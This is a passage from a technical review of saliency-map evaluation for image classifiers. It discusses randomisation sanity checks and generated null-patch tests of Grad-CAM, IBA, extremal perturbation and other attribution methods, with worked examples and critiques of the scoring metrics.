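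The guarantee covers whole superpixels, so if half of one is irrelevant, that half stays in. The 10% allowance also means that a region that supplies only the last few per cent of the score may not appear in any set. DD-CAM makes a similar check, but for a convolutional network it removes whole channels, so its minimal sets do not exclude null locations.

The same procedure also addresses redundancy by using a beam search, which follows several promising candidates at once, to collect as many minimal sets as it can find for each picture. For the network that recognises a Persian cat from either its ears or its whiskers, it would ideally find one set with the ears and another with the whiskers. A single extremal mask with room for only one of these features would miss the other.

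*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (September 2026) instead defines a "complete" explanation as a smallest set of pixels that is both sufficient and necessary for the classification. For the cat, that set must contain both the ears and the whiskers, because removing either alone leaves the class unchanged. It again excludes null pixels, since a set without them would still meet both conditions. The necessity condition serves the same purpose as the deletion half of the hybrid objective, but the region no longer has to fill a fixed size.

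## Random weights: does the heatmap depend on what the model learned?

Grad-CAM, information bottleneck attribution (IBA) and extremal perturbation can each mark an irrelevant region because of the way they compute the heatmap. A more basic fault would be a heatmap that looks the same whatever the network has learned. This fault is easy to miss because a picture can look like an explanation without depending on a classifier. An edge detector, for example, only marks sharp changes in brightness, but it often outlines the object in a photograph. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, found that some widely used attribution methods produced heatmaps strikingly similar to an edge detector's output. They proposed two tests of whether a heatmap depends on the model. One replaces the network's weights with random numbers, and the other trains a network on random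 labels.

### Replacing the weights layer by layer

The weight randomisation test has four steps.

1. Compute the heatmap for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers and compute the heatmap again.
3. Do the same to the next layer down, and continue until every layer is random.
4. After each replacement, measure how similar the new heatmap is to the original.

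Adebayo and colleagues also randomised one layer at a time while leaving the others intact, and got much the same results. They used Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 stages, and smaller networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing).

They measured similarity in several ways. Rank correlation compares how two heatmaps rank the pixels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness and pattern within small windows, here 5 pixels wide. SSIM is 1 for identical heatmaps and close to 0 when a heatmap is compared with random noise.

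The plain gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed when the weights did, but guided backpropagation's heatmaps stayed the same however many layers were random. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the pixels, but sets negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM heatmap by a guided backpropagation one, also failed this test. In another experiment, guided backpropagation gave virtually the same heatmap for a network trained to estimate children's ages from bone X-rays and for one with entirely random weights, so the heatmap could not have helped anyone find an error in what the trained network had learned.

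A random network can produce a recognisable outline because convolution itself responds to edges. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine filter outputs around it are positive. That pattern is the same throughout a uniform area, so every pixel there gets the same gradient. The pattern changes near an edge, so the edge shows up in the heatmap.

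### Random labels

In the companion test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained the same architecture until it predicted the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. This network has memorised its training pictures and does no better than chance on new ones. If its heatmaps barely differ from those of a network trained on the true labels, they cannot explain how the pictures relate to those labels.

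The gradient changed substantially, and Grad-CAM's heatmaps broke into more disconnected pieces. Guided backpropagation's heatmaps changed visibly but still gave positive importance to most of the digit.

On MNIST, though, a correct heatmap might do that as well. The background of these pictures is black, so with black as the reference input, only the strokes of the digit can contribute to any network's output, even if the network has memorised random labels. The result shows that the heatmap could fool a viewer, but it doesn't show that the marked strokes were irrelevant to the second network.

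### Results for the three methods

Grad-CAM passed less clearly than the summary suggests. Its SSIM curve on Inception v3 was among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. This is probably because Grad-CAM's heatmaps are smooth, which raises SSIM even between unrelated heatmaps.

SSIM multiplies two factors for each window. One compares average brightness, and the other compares the pattern:

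(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C).

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two heatmaps inside the window, σ_AB is their covariance, and C is a small constant, usually 0.0009 for heatmaps that run from 0 to 1. If the patterns are unrelated, the covariance is zero, and the factor is 0.0009/0.0209, or about 0.04, for two noisy heatmaps with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the window, but 0.0009/0.0011, or about 0.82, for two smooth ones with a standard deviation of 0.01. Grad-CAM stretches a coarse grid over the picture, so its heatmaps hardly vary within 5 pixels and can score high without any real resemblance.

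Another reason the main experiment was easy for Grad-CAM is that Inception v3, like ResNet-50, ends in the kind of layers for which Grad-CAM's channel weights are correct.

Schulz and colleagues ran the weight test on IBA with 200 ImageNet pictures. Randomising only the final dense layer lowered the mean SSIM by about 0.4. It fell further for two gradient-based methods, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. Heatmaps from guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the class score back through the network layer by layer, remained similar to the originals even after much of the network was randomised.

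IBA therefore depends on the weights above its bottleneck, but the figure of 0.4 is hard to interpret further. Some of the drop may be noise, since IBA's heatmaps vary slightly between runs on the same network. The remaining similarity is partly unavoidable, because randomising only the final layer leaves the features at the bottleneck unchanged. A striking object can therefore stay fairly bright in the heatmap because its activations are unusual.

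The result for the Readout version means little, and Schulz and colleagues say its values are of limited use. They did not retrain the small network that predicts the masks, and its inputs include the output of the final dense layer. After randomisation, it received values unlike any in its training, which could by itself explain a changed heatmap.

To test extremal perturbation, Fong and colleagues progressively randomised VGG-16's weights, from the last dense layer to the first convolutional layer, and report that the masks became significantly different. Their main text shows example pictures but gives no summary number. They ran the test with the hybrid objective, so it doesn't cover the preservation variant, which they used for most of their results.

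A measure of how much the masks overlap before and after randomisation would also need a baseline. Two masks that each cover a random 10% of a picture share on average about 5% of their combined area, and two searches on an unchanged network may not agree completely. The effect of the weights is the difference between the overlap from repeated searches on the same network and the overlap after randomisation. Even if the mask changed, it would not necessarily be meaningful, because the search has to fill the chosen area even when hardly any part of the picture affects the network's output.

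No study appears to have compared all three methods on one scale in the random-weights test. Zhang and colleagues compared InputIBA with all three on other tests, but report this one for InputIBA alone. Across 1,000 pictures, the similarity (SSIM) between its original heatmaps and those made with randomized weights quickly fell towards zero. InputIBA's heatmaps have much finer detail than IBA's, and fine detail lowers SSIM between unrelated heatmaps, so this result doesn't show that InputIBA depends more on the weights than IBA does.

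### What passing and failing can prove

The argument against a method that fails has two premises:

1. A heatmap that explains a network's output must depend on the network's learned weights.
2. This method's heatmap does not depend on them.

It follows that the heatmap does not explain the output. The inference is valid, but the first premise needs qualifying. Two different networks may rely on the same region of a picture, and a correct heatmap would then be the same for both. The heatmap needs to change only when the change in weights alters which regions matter. One unchanged heatmap is therefore weak evidence against a method. The evidence is much stronger if the method gives the same heatmaps for trained and random networks across many pictures.

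Passing the test doesn't prove the converse. For example, suppose a layer with two locations and two channels feeds into a dense layer. The first channel is active at both locations, (1, 1), and the second only at the first location, (1, 0). The table compares a trained dense layer with a random one.

| Dense layer | Weights, channel 1 | Weights, channel 2 | Exact contributions | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
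| Trained | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (4, 0) | (2, 1) |
| Random | (−3, 1) | (4, 2) | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

The heatmap changes from (2, 1) to (2, 0), so Grad-CAM is sensitive to the weights, but both heatmaps are wrong. In the trained network, Grad-CAM marks the second location, which is null. In the random network, it leaves that location blank, although the location supplies half of the score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that Grad-CAM passes these checks, but they found that it marked parts of the picture that their network could not use.

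An even simpler counterexample is a program that uses the network's weights as the seed for a random number generator and displays the resulting noise. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different heatmap, so this useless method would get an almost perfect score.

### What survives in a partly random network

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) centrally object that ranking methods by SSIM favours noisy heatmaps. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, they prove that, for heatmaps whose patterns are not negatively related, SSIM is lowest when the covariance is zero, which uninformative noise achieves. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so gradient-based methods have an advantage in any such ranking.

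Binder and colleagues started from a contradiction between two kinds of test. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP do badly in tests that randomise the model's weights. But these methods did better than the plain gradient and integrated gradients at predicting how much the class score would fall when patches of the picture were blurred in order of importance. This doesn't settle the matter in favour of guided backpropagation. A method that outlines objects could do well in the blurring test simply because the objects usually matter, and the blurred pictures are unnatural.

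Their more important objection is that part of a picture can be irrelevant both before and after the randomisation. The network's lower layers, φ, are still trained, while its upper layers, g, are now random. If φ doesn't respond to some part of the picture, g(φ(x)) cannot respond to it either, whatever the weights of g. A correct heatmap should leave that part dark both times, which makes the two heatmaps more similar. A ranking by dissimilarity can therefore penalise a method for correctly keeping importance off an irrelevant region.

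Binder and colleagues illustrate this with a VGG-16 in which they randomised every layer above the twelfth. LRP heatmaps left a lake surface, skin and grass dark both before and after the randomisation. The argument doesn't cover regions that the lower layers detect and only the upper layers filter out. One example is the second location in the table, which was null until the random weights connected it to the output.

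Strong activations also tend to stay influential after the weights are randomised. Suppose the upper layers have random weights with an average of zero and receive two groups of positive activations, equal in number, with one group at least ten times as strong as the other. If the strong group's total contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem shows that the weak group has at most about a 3% chance of matching or exceeding it. If there are a hundred times as many weak activations as strong ones, the limit rises to 25%. A heatmap that follows the activations will therefore often, and correctly, look similar to the original.

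Some architectures preserve even more, such as ResNet-34, whose skip connections carry a copy of the signal around certain layers. When Binder and colleagues randomised one convolutional layer near the end of the network, the class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones. The LRP heatmap barely changed, as a faithful explanation should when the network itself has barely changed.

These points apply mainly to networks that are still partly trained. They are a weaker defence of guided backpropagation, whose heatmap also persisted when every layer was random. Binder and colleagues accept that a heatmap should respond to changes in the model, but conclude that researchers should use the test as a yes-or-no check and not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest comparing heatmaps only where the network's response can change, though such refinements would have to suit each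 architecture. Randomising from the input upwards would remove the strong activations that the usual order leaves in place.

### Signs, measures and multiplied inputs

Whether a method passes the randomisation test can depend on how the experimenter processes its heatmap. If randomisation turns the scores (3, −2, 1) into (−3, 2, −1), every sign flips but the absolute values stay the same. Adebayo and colleagues tested integrated gradients on Inception v3. The rank correlation between the original and randomised heatmaps stayed high when they took absolute values, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. According to Binder and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly objected in 2018 that integrated gradients passes if one keeps the signs.

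Schulz and colleagues had the same problem with LRP, whose heatmaps were sometimes reversed. They compared the original heatmap with both the heatmap after randomization and its negative, and kept the higher similarity. This rule treats a reversed heatmap as unchanged, but by Sundararajan and Taly's reasoning the reversal is a change, so the method would pass the test. The dispute doesn't affect the standard heatmaps of Grad-CAM, IBA and extremal perturbation, because they contain no negative scores.

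When the weights are randomized, heatmaps from methods that multiply the gradient by the pixel values can look unchanged for another reason. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, found that the multiplication carries the input's structure into the heatmap whatever the weights are. For example, a black pixel with the value 0 scores 0 in every network. They also report that conclusions drawn from images do not transfer directly to text.

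### Pictures that are too easy

When a picture has a single object in the centre, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to it. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that this confounds the weight test. The task determines both what the trained network learns and what the test pictures look like, so the two networks' heatmaps may agree because of the task and not because the method ignores the model.

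They designed tasks in which the correct heatmaps for trained and random networks should differ. In one task, they placed two small photographs together, such as an espresso and a baboon, and let only one of them determine the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to an accuracy of about 77%. In their examples, guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. In another task, the network had to detect whether an MNIST digit was missing its lower half. Guided backpropagation also gave clearly different heatmaps for the trained and random networks on this task.

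So guided backpropagation does respond to the model's weights in some settings, despite its failure on ordinary photographs. However, Yona and Greenfeld tested only this method and the plain gradient, and they rely on example heatmaps. On the original ImageNet pictures, a user still couldn't tell from a guided backpropagation heatmap whether the network had learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that, once the task is suitable, the condition may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

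### Current use

The test has become a routine check for new methods. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) reports that a network trained to produce masks passes it, and *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends both the weight test and the label test to networks that locate objects. A textbook, *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), calls the weight test a necessary condition that even the simplest method should meet. The test can show only that a method is sensitive to the model's parameters, and *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) uses it on a ResNet-18 to show this for a new method.

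Researchers can also modify a failing method until it passes the random-weights test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) does this for LRP and for the product of gradient and input, by using the gradients of all the class scores and setting some pixels to zero. The paper suggests that this may also improve the heatmaps by removing irrelevant features, but passing the test is not evidence that it does. The paper also calls for checks that disrupt the network less.

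*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomised the layers of the HiT transformer and found little similarity between the heatmaps before and after, although Pearson correlation was higher than rank correlation. The paper takes the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". Noise would also have produced low similarity, so that claim needs a test in which the experimenter knows which regions the model can or cannot use.

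## Features generated to be irrelevant: the 2022 test of nine methods

A heatmap can depend on the network's weights and still mark the wrong places, so a stronger test needs a region that the experimenter knows to be irrelevant. Khakzar and colleagues use the network under study to generate such regions. They start with an image of random noise and adjust the pixels of one patch until it raises the score of one class. Then they adjust a second patch until it raises the score of another class but leaves the first class's score unchanged. A heatmap for the first class should mark the first patch but not the second.

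An irrelevant patch has to be generated using the network itself, because whether a patch affects the output depends on the network. Pasting in a square of random pixels would be simpler, but Khakzar points out that such a square could change the output merely because it is unlike the training pictures.

### Generating a null patch

Call the first patch A and the second N, for null. Write s(A, N) for the logit of class a when the noise image contains both patches, s(A) or s(N) when it contains only one, and s(∅) for the noise alone. The network's weights stay fixed, and only the patches change. Patch A maximises s(A) or brings it to a chosen value. Patch N minimises

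L + [s(A, N) − s(A)]² + [s(N) − s(∅)]².

The loss L falls as the score of the other class, b, rises. Its two squares penalise any effect of N on class a, once with A present and once with A absent. In a picture with two patches, a null feature is defined as one for which both effects are zero. Suppose the logit of class a is 1 for the noise alone, 15 with A, 1.5 with N and 14 with both. The squares then sum to (14 − 15)² + (1.5 − 1)² = 1.25, and the search continues to adjust N.

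Searching over the pixels directly tends to get stuck in poor solutions, so Khakzar and colleagues produce each patch with a decoder, a network that turns a random input into an image, and adjust the decoder's weights instead. The decoder starts untrained. *Deep Image Prior* (Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky, 2018) had shown that the structure of an untrained convolutional network already favours natural-looking images. The decoder makes the patches look somewhat like their classes, which isn't required for the test but makes the examples easier to read. The search also moves the patches around so that their effect doesn't depend on one position.

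The terms of the loss are hard to balance. In the supplement, which Khakzar reprints in his thesis, the weight of each squared term is the hyperbolic tangent of the relative change the patch causes in the logit, averaged over recent steps. A steady change of 100% gives a weight of 0.76, and a change of 7% gives 0.07. The loss therefore pushes N less strongly as N approaches irrelevance. The search stops when the remaining effect falls below a threshold.

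### Results for the nine methods

Khakzar and colleagues generated 1,000 images for randomly chosen classes of a network trained on ImageNet and computed heatmaps with nine methods. Besides the methods already described, these included FullGrad, which adds up gradients and constants from every layer, and DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by passing contributions back through the network. Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a reference input to the image.

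The table gives the scores in all four of their tests. Lower is better in the first three columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Method | Null patch | One patch, two classes | Two patches, two classes | Duplicated evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremal perturbation | 0.047 | 0.759 | 0.039 | −0.680 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.135 | 0.050 | 0.176 | 0.243 |
| IBA | 0.211 | 0.295 | 0.191 | −0.223 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.452 | 0.845 | 0.469 | −0.571 |
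| Integrated gradients | 0.534 | 0.759 | 0.344 | 0.212 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.979 | 0.555 | 0.703 |
| Gradient | 0.835 | 0.684 | 0.469 | 0.310 |
| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.951 | 0.931 | −0.130 |
| DeepSHAP | 1.03 | 0.934 | 0.507 | 0.221 |

Extremal perturbation, Grad-CAM and IBA keep importance off the null patch much better than the other six methods. Lower scores are better, and the next best method, Grad-CAM++, scores more than twice as high as IBA. DeepSHAP comes last, although it approximates Shapley values, which are zero by definition for a null feature. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that its backpropagation step causes the failure, since other gradient methods fail too.

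The null patch is hard to ignore because the search has made it strongly activate the network for another class. A method that marks any strongly activating region will mark both patches, though it can look accurate on an ordinary photograph. Khakzar and his colleagues note in the supplement that if only one region strongly activates the network, methods such as FullGrad and Grad-CAM++ will find it. They add that guided backpropagation and integrated gradients both mark the null patch, although they had scored well in an earlier test that removed pixels.

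### What the null-patch score measures

The paper describes the score as the importance on the null patch divided by the total importance, but the printed formula sums over patch A in the numerator. If the formula were correct, extremal perturbation's score of 0.047 would mean that it nearly always missed the patch that mattered, and FullGrad would have found it every time. The example pictures and the discussion suggest the opposite, so the subscript A is presumably a misprint.

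The denominator is probably the importance on A rather than the heatmap's total, though only the code that produced the scores can settle this. If it were the total, FullGrad's 1.00 would mean that all of its importance lay on N and none on A. But Khakzar and colleagues suggest that FullGrad marks every feature in the picture, and they observe that it produces the same heatmap for both classes. A heatmap with 10 units on A and 10 on N has at most half of its importance on N, but its ratio of N to A is 1. A ratio can also exceed 1, as DeepSHAP's 1.03 does, whereas a share of the total can do so only if some scores are negative.

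If the figures are ratios, Grad-CAM gives the null patch roughly 12% of the importance it assigns to the two patches, IBA gives it 17%, and extremal perturbation gives it between 4% and 5%. FullGrad divides the importance equally between the two. The ranking is the same whether or not the figures are ratios.

Under both readings, the metric doesn't measure how much importance falls outside the patches. Khakzar and colleagues write in their preprint that it considers only the features and not the background, and in the published version that they use the background only for scaling. Yet the background is the part of the image most certain to be irrelevant, because it already consists of the reference values and "removing" any of it changes nothing. If a heatmap puts 10 units of importance on A, 0.5 on N and 20 on the background, the ratio of N to A is an excellent 0.05, although about two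 thirds of the importance is spurious.

Extremal perturbation benefits most from this omission. Its mask has to fill a fixed area, and any excess tends to fall around the evidence. In this test, the excess falls on the noise around A, which the metric doesn't count. The score of 0.047 shows that the mask rarely covers the other patch, but it is little help in judging how tightly the mask fits the evidence. The paper gives neither the patch size nor the mask area, so readers can't estimate the excess.

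Extremal perturbation's average of 0.047 could also arise in two ways. The method might faintly mark every null patch, or it might mark the null patch as brightly as A in about one image in 20. The second seems at least as likely, since the method's masks consist mostly of zeros and ones. The table has no error bars, but with 1,000 images, chance is unlikely to explain the gaps between the three methods. Even if the individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of each average would be only about 0.016.

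### How irrelevant the null patch is

Khakzar and colleagues write that their framework guarantees that the null patch does not contribute, but they also report that removing it changed the output by an average of 7.12% of its value. If a null patch supplies 7% of the output, a correct heatmap should show that, and the ideal test score would be nearer 0.07 than 0. If the patch lowers the output by 7%, a heatmap that omits negative evidence should give it no importance. The published average doesn't distinguish these cases, so extremal perturbation's lead over Grad-CAM is only slightly larger than the uncertainty about the ideal test score.

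The average also combines cases where the same change has a very different relative size. A shift of 0.5 is 3% of a logit of 15, which could occur with A present, but 50% of a logit of 1, which could occur with only noise around N.

Another difficulty is that the condition applies to the patch as a whole. Suppose one half of N raises the logit of class a by 3 and the other half lowers it by 3. The whole patch is then null, even though neither half is. Such cancellation is plausible because the search optimizes N to excite the network and requires only that its net effect on class a be zero. A detailed heatmap could correctly mark both halves, and if the experimenter takes absolute values, the two would add up instead of cancelling. Khakzar makes the related point elsewhere in his thesis that the Shapley value of a group of pixels is not the sum of the pixels' own Shapley values. The comparison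 may therefore put pixel-level methods, such as the gradient and integrated gradients, at an unfair disadvantage to the three winners, whose heatmaps are too coarse to separate small parts of a patch.

The null patch N isn't quite null for IBA. The supplement applies a softmax to the network's output, so the output that N leaves unchanged must be the logit. IBA's objective uses the class probability, which N lowers by raising the logit of class b, just as the cat in the corner made a dog less probable. The objective therefore strongly favors removing N, whereas removing a truly null region would bring only a small saving in information. This should make the test easier for IBA, but its score of 0.211 is still the highest of the three.

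The reference inputs, which stand in for removed features, also differ. N has no effect when it is replaced with noise pixels, but extremal perturbation replaces regions with blur, and IBA replaces hidden features with noise. A patch that has no effect under one replacement may have an effect under another. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives an extreme case, in which a method satisfies the null-feature condition but still assigns importance to a variable that the model ignores. This happens when the replacement values depend on the variables that remain.

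For example, suppose a network detects cows using only the centre of a picture, and it is given a picture of an empty pasture. To measure the effect of the surrounding grass alone, an inpainting model fills in the centre to match the grass, and sometimes paints a cow there. The grass then raises the cow score, although the network does not use the grass. Khakzar and colleagues avoid this particular problem because the noise that replaces one patch does not depend on the other patch.

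### A favourable network for Grad-CAM

Khakzar and colleagues also applied IBA and Grad-CAM++ at four depths of a ResNet. At the deepest, the null-patch scores were 0.211 for IBA and 0.453 for Grad-CAM++, almost exactly as in the main table, so the main comparison very probably used the same network and depth. ResNets end in the kind of layers for which Grad-CAM's channel weights are exact. Grad-CAM's good score of 0.135 therefore comes from a setting without its main source of spurious importance, and the score doesn't carry over to VGG-16.

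Khakzar and colleagues attribute the importance Grad-CAM still assigns to the null patch, N, to the method's low resolution. The choice of reference could also contribute. At the last layer, Grad-CAM measures each cell against features of zero, while the test measures each patch against noise. Suppose every cell over plain noise adds 1 to the total for class a, and every cell over patch A adds 8. If replacing N with noise leaves the logit unchanged, and each patch affects only the cells above it, the cells over N must also add 1 on average. For patches of equal size, the ratio of N's importance to A's is then 0.125, even for a perfectly sharp heatmap.

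Grad-CAM++ does much worse than Grad-CAM on the same layer, probably because it drops negative gradients. Here is an example of a last layer with three channels and two positions, one over each patch.

| Channel | Activation over A | Activation over N | Weight for class a | Grad-CAM++ weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Patch N activates one channel that supports class a and one that counts against it, and the two cancel. Before rescaling, the Grad-CAM totals for A and N are in the ratio 8 to 0. Grad-CAM++ keeps the supporting channel and discards the opposing one, which gives totals of 1.33 and 1, so the null patch is three quarters as bright as the evidence in A. The search for a null patch encourages such cancellation because N has to activate many channels for class b, and it can leave the score for class a unchanged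 only if their effects on that score cancel.

### Results at earlier layers

Khakzar and colleagues tested IBA and Grad-CAM++ at each of the ResNet's four stages. For a 224 × 224 pixel image, the grids at these stages have 56, 28, 14 and 7 cells per side.

| Method and test | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBA, null patch | 0.315 | 0.311 | 0.201 | 0.211 |
| IBA, two patches | 0.327 | 0.337 | 0.207 | 0.191 |
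| IBA, one patch | 0.219 | 0.237 | 0.158 | 0.295 |
| Grad-CAM++, null patch | 0.827 | 0.906 | 0.815 | 0.453 |
| Grad-CAM++, two patches | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.899 | 0.469 |
| Grad-CAM++, one patch | 0.979 | 0.823 | 0.761 | 0.845 |

The main table reports IBA's score at stage 4 of the ResNet, where the grid is 7 × 7. In VGG-16, Schulz and colleagues placed the bottleneck at a 28 × 28 grid. The ResNet stage with that resolution is stage 2, where IBA's score is 0.311, almost 50% higher than at stage 4. The main table therefore makes IBA look better than it would at the resolution its designers used on VGG-16. The 7 × 7 grid also loses the fine detail that distinguishes IBA from Grad-CAM. Even with a score of 0.311, IBA would remain third of the nine methods.

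Khakzar and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM++ and IBA satisfy the axioms only at the final layer, and advise applying them to deep layers. This advice is clearly sound for Grad-CAM++. Its early heatmaps hardly change with the class, as expected when early filters respond to edges in both patches and each filter has a single weight. For IBA, the evidence supports using the deeper half of the network, but not the last stage in particular. Stage 3 does slightly better than the last stage on the null patch, slightly worse with two patches, and much better with one patch. It also has twice the resolution in each direction.

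### Two patches and two classes

Class sensitivity requires a method to produce different heatmaps for classes that depend on different evidence. In the first of two tests, the image contains patch A for class a and patch B for class b. Khakzar and colleagues compute a heatmap for each class. They take the smaller of the two scores at each pixel of the two patches, add these up, and divide the sum by the importance that each heatmap assigns to its own class's patch.

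If each heatmap puts 10 units on its own patch and 2 on the other, the overlap is 2 + 2 = 4 and the score is 4/20 = 0.2. Identical heatmaps score 1, and heatmaps that don't overlap score 0. The three methods do best, with scores of 0.039 for extremal perturbation, 0.176 for Grad-CAM and 0.191 for IBA. The next best, integrated gradients, scores 0.344.

The patches in this test meet a weaker condition than N did. The search makes sure that removing A doesn't change the score for class b while B is present, but it doesn't check what A does without B. *Null importance* (2026) draws the same distinction for statistical models, where a feature can add nothing when all the others are available and still contribute when only some of them are.

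Suppose the logit for class b is 1 for the noise, 6 with A alone, 15 with B alone and 15 with both. These values satisfy the condition, but A is not null for class b. Its Shapley value is ½(5 + 0) = 2.5, compared with 11.5 for B. If the same holds for class a with the patches exchanged, heatmaps that match the Shapley values exactly would score 5/23, or about 0.22, which is worse than the scores of all three methods. Some of the overlap in Grad-CAM's and IBA's heatmaps may therefore be correct, and extremal perturbation's near-zero score may partly reflect its tendency to leave out redundant evidence.

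### One patch and a class without evidence

The three methods differ widely on the second class-sensitivity test. The image contains only patch A, which supports class a and was generated to have no effect on the score for class b. Khakzar and colleagues again compute a heatmap for each class, and the heatmap for b should not mark A. In practice, A still had an average effect on b's score of 6.49% of the output. Lower scores are better on this test. Grad-CAM scores 0.050, IBA 0.295 and extremal perturbation 0.759, which is worse than the plain gradient's 0.684.

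This situation arises whenever someone asks about a class unrelated to the picture, such as why a photograph of a dog got its score for "airliner". In an example from Khakzar and colleagues, IBA and extremal perturbation mark the same patch for both classes. Khakzar and colleagues suggest that methods based on removal may all mark the only predictive feature in the picture, even if it predicts another class.

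Extremal perturbation has to fill a fixed area, which explains much of this. Suppose A covers ten of an image's 100 cells and raises the logit for class b by 0.03, while the noise adds nothing. With an area of 10%, the best mask covers exactly A. The area term then pushes the mask values to 0 and 1, so the heatmap looks the same as if A had raised the logit by 30.

If A slightly lowered the logit for class b, the search should avoid it. But extremal perturbation surrounds the region it keeps with blur, and blurred noise is an almost even grey. A patch that has no effect on the logit when surrounded by noise may well raise it when the patch is the only part of the image with edges and texture. The search would then select A more often than small chance effects alone would cause.

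IBA doesn't have to keep a region of any particular size, and removing A even improves its objective, because A lowers the probability of class b by raising that of class a. This may be why IBA does better. But IBA stops after ten updates, and where it removes features only partly, unusual activations count for more bits than ordinary ones. In an image of plain noise with a single object-like patch, the unusual activations are likely to be in that patch.

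Grad-CAM can give A a low or negative total for class b, because each channel has a different weight for each class. Software then rescales the remaining positive totals. Khakzar and colleagues report in the preprint that the resulting heatmap for class b highlights places other than the patch. The only other place in this image is the noise. That importance is also spurious relative to the test's reference, although cells over noise can contribute to the logit relative to features of zero. Grad-CAM's heatmap correctly shows that the patch does not support class b, but a viewer could still mistake the highlighted noise for evidence.

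The metric for this test also needs caution. For each heatmap, Khakzar and colleagues divide the average score inside the patch by the average outside, then correlate this contrast for class a with the contrast for class b. The correlation measures whether the two contrasts rise and fall together, not how large they are. The table shows two hypothetical methods on three images.

| Method | Contrast for class a | Contrast for class b | Correlation |
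|---|---|---|---|
| Marks A faintly for class b | 8, 10, 12 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1 |
| Marks A strongly for class b | 8, 10, 12 | 10, 8, 10 | 0 |

The first method gives A, on average, no more importance for class b than it gives the noise, yet it receives the worst possible score, while the second marks A strongly for both classes and receives a perfect score. Khakzar and his colleagues criticise an earlier test for a similar reason. Under that test, which used the correlation between heatmaps for different classes, the gradient counted as class-sensitive, but they think only the noise in the heatmaps had changed. The example pictures support their account of the three methods, but the scores of 0.050, 0.295 and 0.759 do not measure how much spurious importance each method produces.

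### Duplicated evidence

In the last test, the search generates two patches that support the same class, so that the logit has the same value with either patch as with both. The evidence is therefore redundant, as in the model f = max(A, B). Khakzar and colleagues want a method to give both patches equal importance. They measure this by correlating the importance assigned to the two patches across images. The correlation is 0.243 for Grad-CAM, −0.223 for IBA and −0.680 for extremal perturbation.

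The negative values are expected because both searches can drop one of two redundant patches. IBA's weaker tendency is consistent with a penalty that is sometimes lower when the patches share the signal. In the preprint's examples, Khakzar and colleagues observe that both methods can favour a single patch, but they note that extremal perturbation may keep part of each.

This correlation also doesn't measure how equally a method divides importance between the two patches. If a method divides its importance 49 to 51, 50 to 50 and 51 to 49 in three images, the correlation is −1, although the shares are almost equal. If it always gives one patch ten times as much as the other, with totals that vary from image to image, the correlation is 1. A mask with a fixed area is especially likely to produce a negative correlation, because area used on one patch is unavailable for the other. The −0.680 therefore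 partly reflects the fixed area, regardless of which regions the search tends to select.

The same objection may explain the score of −0.571 for Grad-CAM++, which was designed for pictures with several objects of the same class. Guided backpropagation has the highest score, 0.703, but it also marks the null patch. Khakzar and colleagues warn that a method may mark both duplicates because it marks everything, so they interpret this column only together with the others.

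If the network was indeed the ResNet, its logit is a sum over the cells of the last layer. The gains from the two redundant patches that the search created would then add up if no cell responded to both. But the two patches together raise the logit only as much as either does alone, so some cells must respond to one patch differently when the other is present. Their windows are wide enough to cover both. A cell's position is therefore an unreliable guide to the pixels behind its score, even in a network where Grad-CAM divides the logit among the cells correctly.

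### From noise images to photographs

The test images look nothing like photographs, but Khakzar and colleagues argue that an attribution method should identify the contributions of features for any input, however unusual. This is a good reason to count the failures. If a method marks a patch that has almost no effect on the output, its explanation of that image is wrong, even if such an image would never occur.

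The test provides weaker evidence for the successes than for the failures. In the published paper, Khakzar and colleagues describe class activation mapping, extremal perturbation and IBA as trustworthy with respect to null features and class sensitivity, except for images that contain only one feature. Khakzar is more cautious in his thesis, where he writes that the design can reveal examples that break an axiom but cannot prove that a method satisfies it. A method that passes on 1,000 noise images might still fail on photographs, or on a network with a different final layer.

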